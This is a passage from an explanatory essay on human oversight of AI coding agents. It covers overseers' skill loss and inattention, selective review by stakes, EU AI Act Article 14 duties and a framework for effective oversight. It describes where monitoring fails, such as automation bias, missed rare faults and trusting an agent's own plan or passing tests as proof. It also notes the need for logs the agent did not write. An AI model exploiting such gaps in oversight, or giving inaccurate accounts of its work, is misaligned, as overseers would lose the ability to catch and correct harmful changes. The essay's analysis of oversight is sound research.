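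The evidence on overseers of AI agents is weaker. It includes a blog post, an anonymous Reddit post and the interviews with 17 developers. These people describe boredom, inattention and distance from the code, but nobody tested their ability to find errors before and after they started supervising agents. The older automation experiments did measure overseers, but mostly over minutes or hours, which is too short to distinguish a lapse that ends with a break from a lasting loss of skill.

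Mitchell and colleagues can answer that they are writing about people who are both users and overseers. That fairly describes a programmer with a coding agent, but not an employee who only reviews work and never did it by hand.

Their slogan also goes beyond their argument, which is mainly about lost practice. A programmer who becomes a manager stops writing code too, and may lose the same skills without overseeing any AI. Researchers could compare programmers who spend a year reviewing agents' code, writing code by hand, or doing neither. If the reviewers kept more of their checking skill than those who did neither, overseeing would be preserving skill, though less well than writing code does. The remedy would then be regular manual work, whereas rest would help more if the problem was fatigue.

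Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also point to the growing number of complaints from users, and argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. Complaints from early users are weak evidence of how those users will cope in five years. The argument about speed is more persuasive, because experience with one model may be of little help with the next.

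### Supervising less, or more selectively

A more optimistic reading is that experienced users still supervise, but more selectively. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most developers rarely watched agents work. They reduced the need to watch by agreeing a plan with the agent and breaking large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and they reviewed the results afterwards. The researchers suspect that developers rarely monitor agents live partly because agents finish small tasks quickly.

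The developers also adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, much as an ideal monitor would. One read and approved "every single line" of serious software that other systems depended on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users is also consistent with this kind of monitoring.

Selective review can be very efficient. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes that are equally likely to be faulty, but a fault in any of ten particular changes would do 100 times as much harm as a fault in any of the others. A programmer who reviews only those ten covers 92% of the potential harm. If she wrongly considers two of them unimportant and skips them, her coverage falls to 73%.

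The case for selective supervision therefore depends on how well people choose what to check. If they check the work they feel they understand least, Endsley's evidence on self-assessment suggests they will choose poorly. Choosing by the stakes seems safer, because a programmer can know that a command affects customers' data without knowing whether she has lost track of the agent. But this approach fails when a routine change has consequences nobody anticipated.

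The developers' shortcuts are less reassuring than their priorities. Some treated an agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, or assumed that passing tests guaranteed correct code. Mitchell and colleagues cite these shortcuts as evidence that oversight is getting worse. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so the overlap isn't surprising. The interviews can't show which interpretation is right, because the researchers didn't count the errors that developers missed or compare them with less experienced users. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

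Selective supervision is probably better than spreading attention evenly over hundreds of prompts. Researchers don't yet know whether experienced users do it well enough, but they could find out by planting faults in both high-stakes and low-stakes work and checking whether these users catch more of the high-stakes ones.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The next table compares the abilities overseers need under the article with research on what people can do. It uses Mitchell and colleagues' paraphrase of those abilities.

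| What overseers should be able to do | What the research suggests |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do | Difficult when the system changes often or its workings are opaque |
| Monitor it for anomalies | People miss many failures when these are rare or other work competes for attention |
| Stay alert to automation bias | Instructions and training don't prevent it, though experience of failures helps with similar ones |
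| Interpret its output | Better information helps, but volunteers with the best display still approved a quarter of harmful actions |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Possible if they have recognised the error, have enough time and the action is reversible |
| Intervene or stop it | Often quick and safe with agents, once someone has noticed a problem |

People are best at the tasks in the last row, and a stop button is also the easiest safeguard for a company to provide. The research gives more reason to worry about the steps that come before someone presses the button.

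Under the Act, overseers must have support. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk on the rules by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at TU Dresden. Oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider who develops the system must decide on the oversight measures, which may be built into the system or left to the organisation that uses it. That organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

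These duties address some causes of failure, such as poor training. But according to Lauber-Rönsberg, the Act contains few specifications on technical design, and it remains an open question how to judge whether oversight is effective enough. A company could appoint a competent person, provide a good interface, and still not know whether that person catches 90% of harmful outputs or 10%. US nuclear guidance, which requires demonstrations with real crews, would be a stricter model.

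Much use of AI agents may also fall outside the rule, because it applies only to high-risk systems and people who use AI privately have no duty to oversee it. Lauber-Rönsberg treats how to oversee more autonomous agents as an unresolved question.

### What effective oversight would require

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is one attempt to say what overseers need. It came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Under this definition, having someone in the loop does not by itself make oversight effective.

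They give five preconditions, three for monitoring and two for intervention. To monitor, overseers must have the relevant information, be able to detect the important signs in it, and interpret those signs correctly. To intervene, overseers must be able to act, which takes authority, skill and willingness as well as awareness of the situation, and there must be an intervention that works in the circumstances.

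A programmer overseeing an agent that changes a company's payment software, for example, needs to see the original request, the changed code and a log that the agent did not write. She also needs enough time to find a suspicious change among the harmless ones, and enough knowledge of payment systems to see that it would charge some customers twice. Her manager must let her delay a release without penalty, and she must be able to block the change before it reaches customers or reverse the charges afterwards. If any of these is missing, the others may not help much.

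The programmer shouldn't have to do all of the oversight alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers. In real-time oversight, the programmer checks individual changes and can stop them. In systemic oversight, an engineer looks for patterns over weeks, such as faults that several reviewers missed, and then changes the agent or its permissions. In compliance oversight, someone makes sure the company meets its legal and contractual duties. One person may fill several roles. Systemic oversight is especially useful for agents because it can find problems that no single reviewer could see.

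The framework comes with a template for documenting who monitors what and how they can intervene. Gaube and colleagues applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They didn't test whether overseers who use the template catch more errors, and none of the four cases involved a coding agent.

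Gaube and colleagues also accept that people may not be able to oversee systems of several interacting agents in real time, and suggest that these systems may need guardrails set before deployment. If the company in the example ran dozens of agents that changed each other's code, the programmer's approval might no longer be much of a safeguard. The company would then do better to let the agents make only changes whose worst consequences it could tolerate or reverse.
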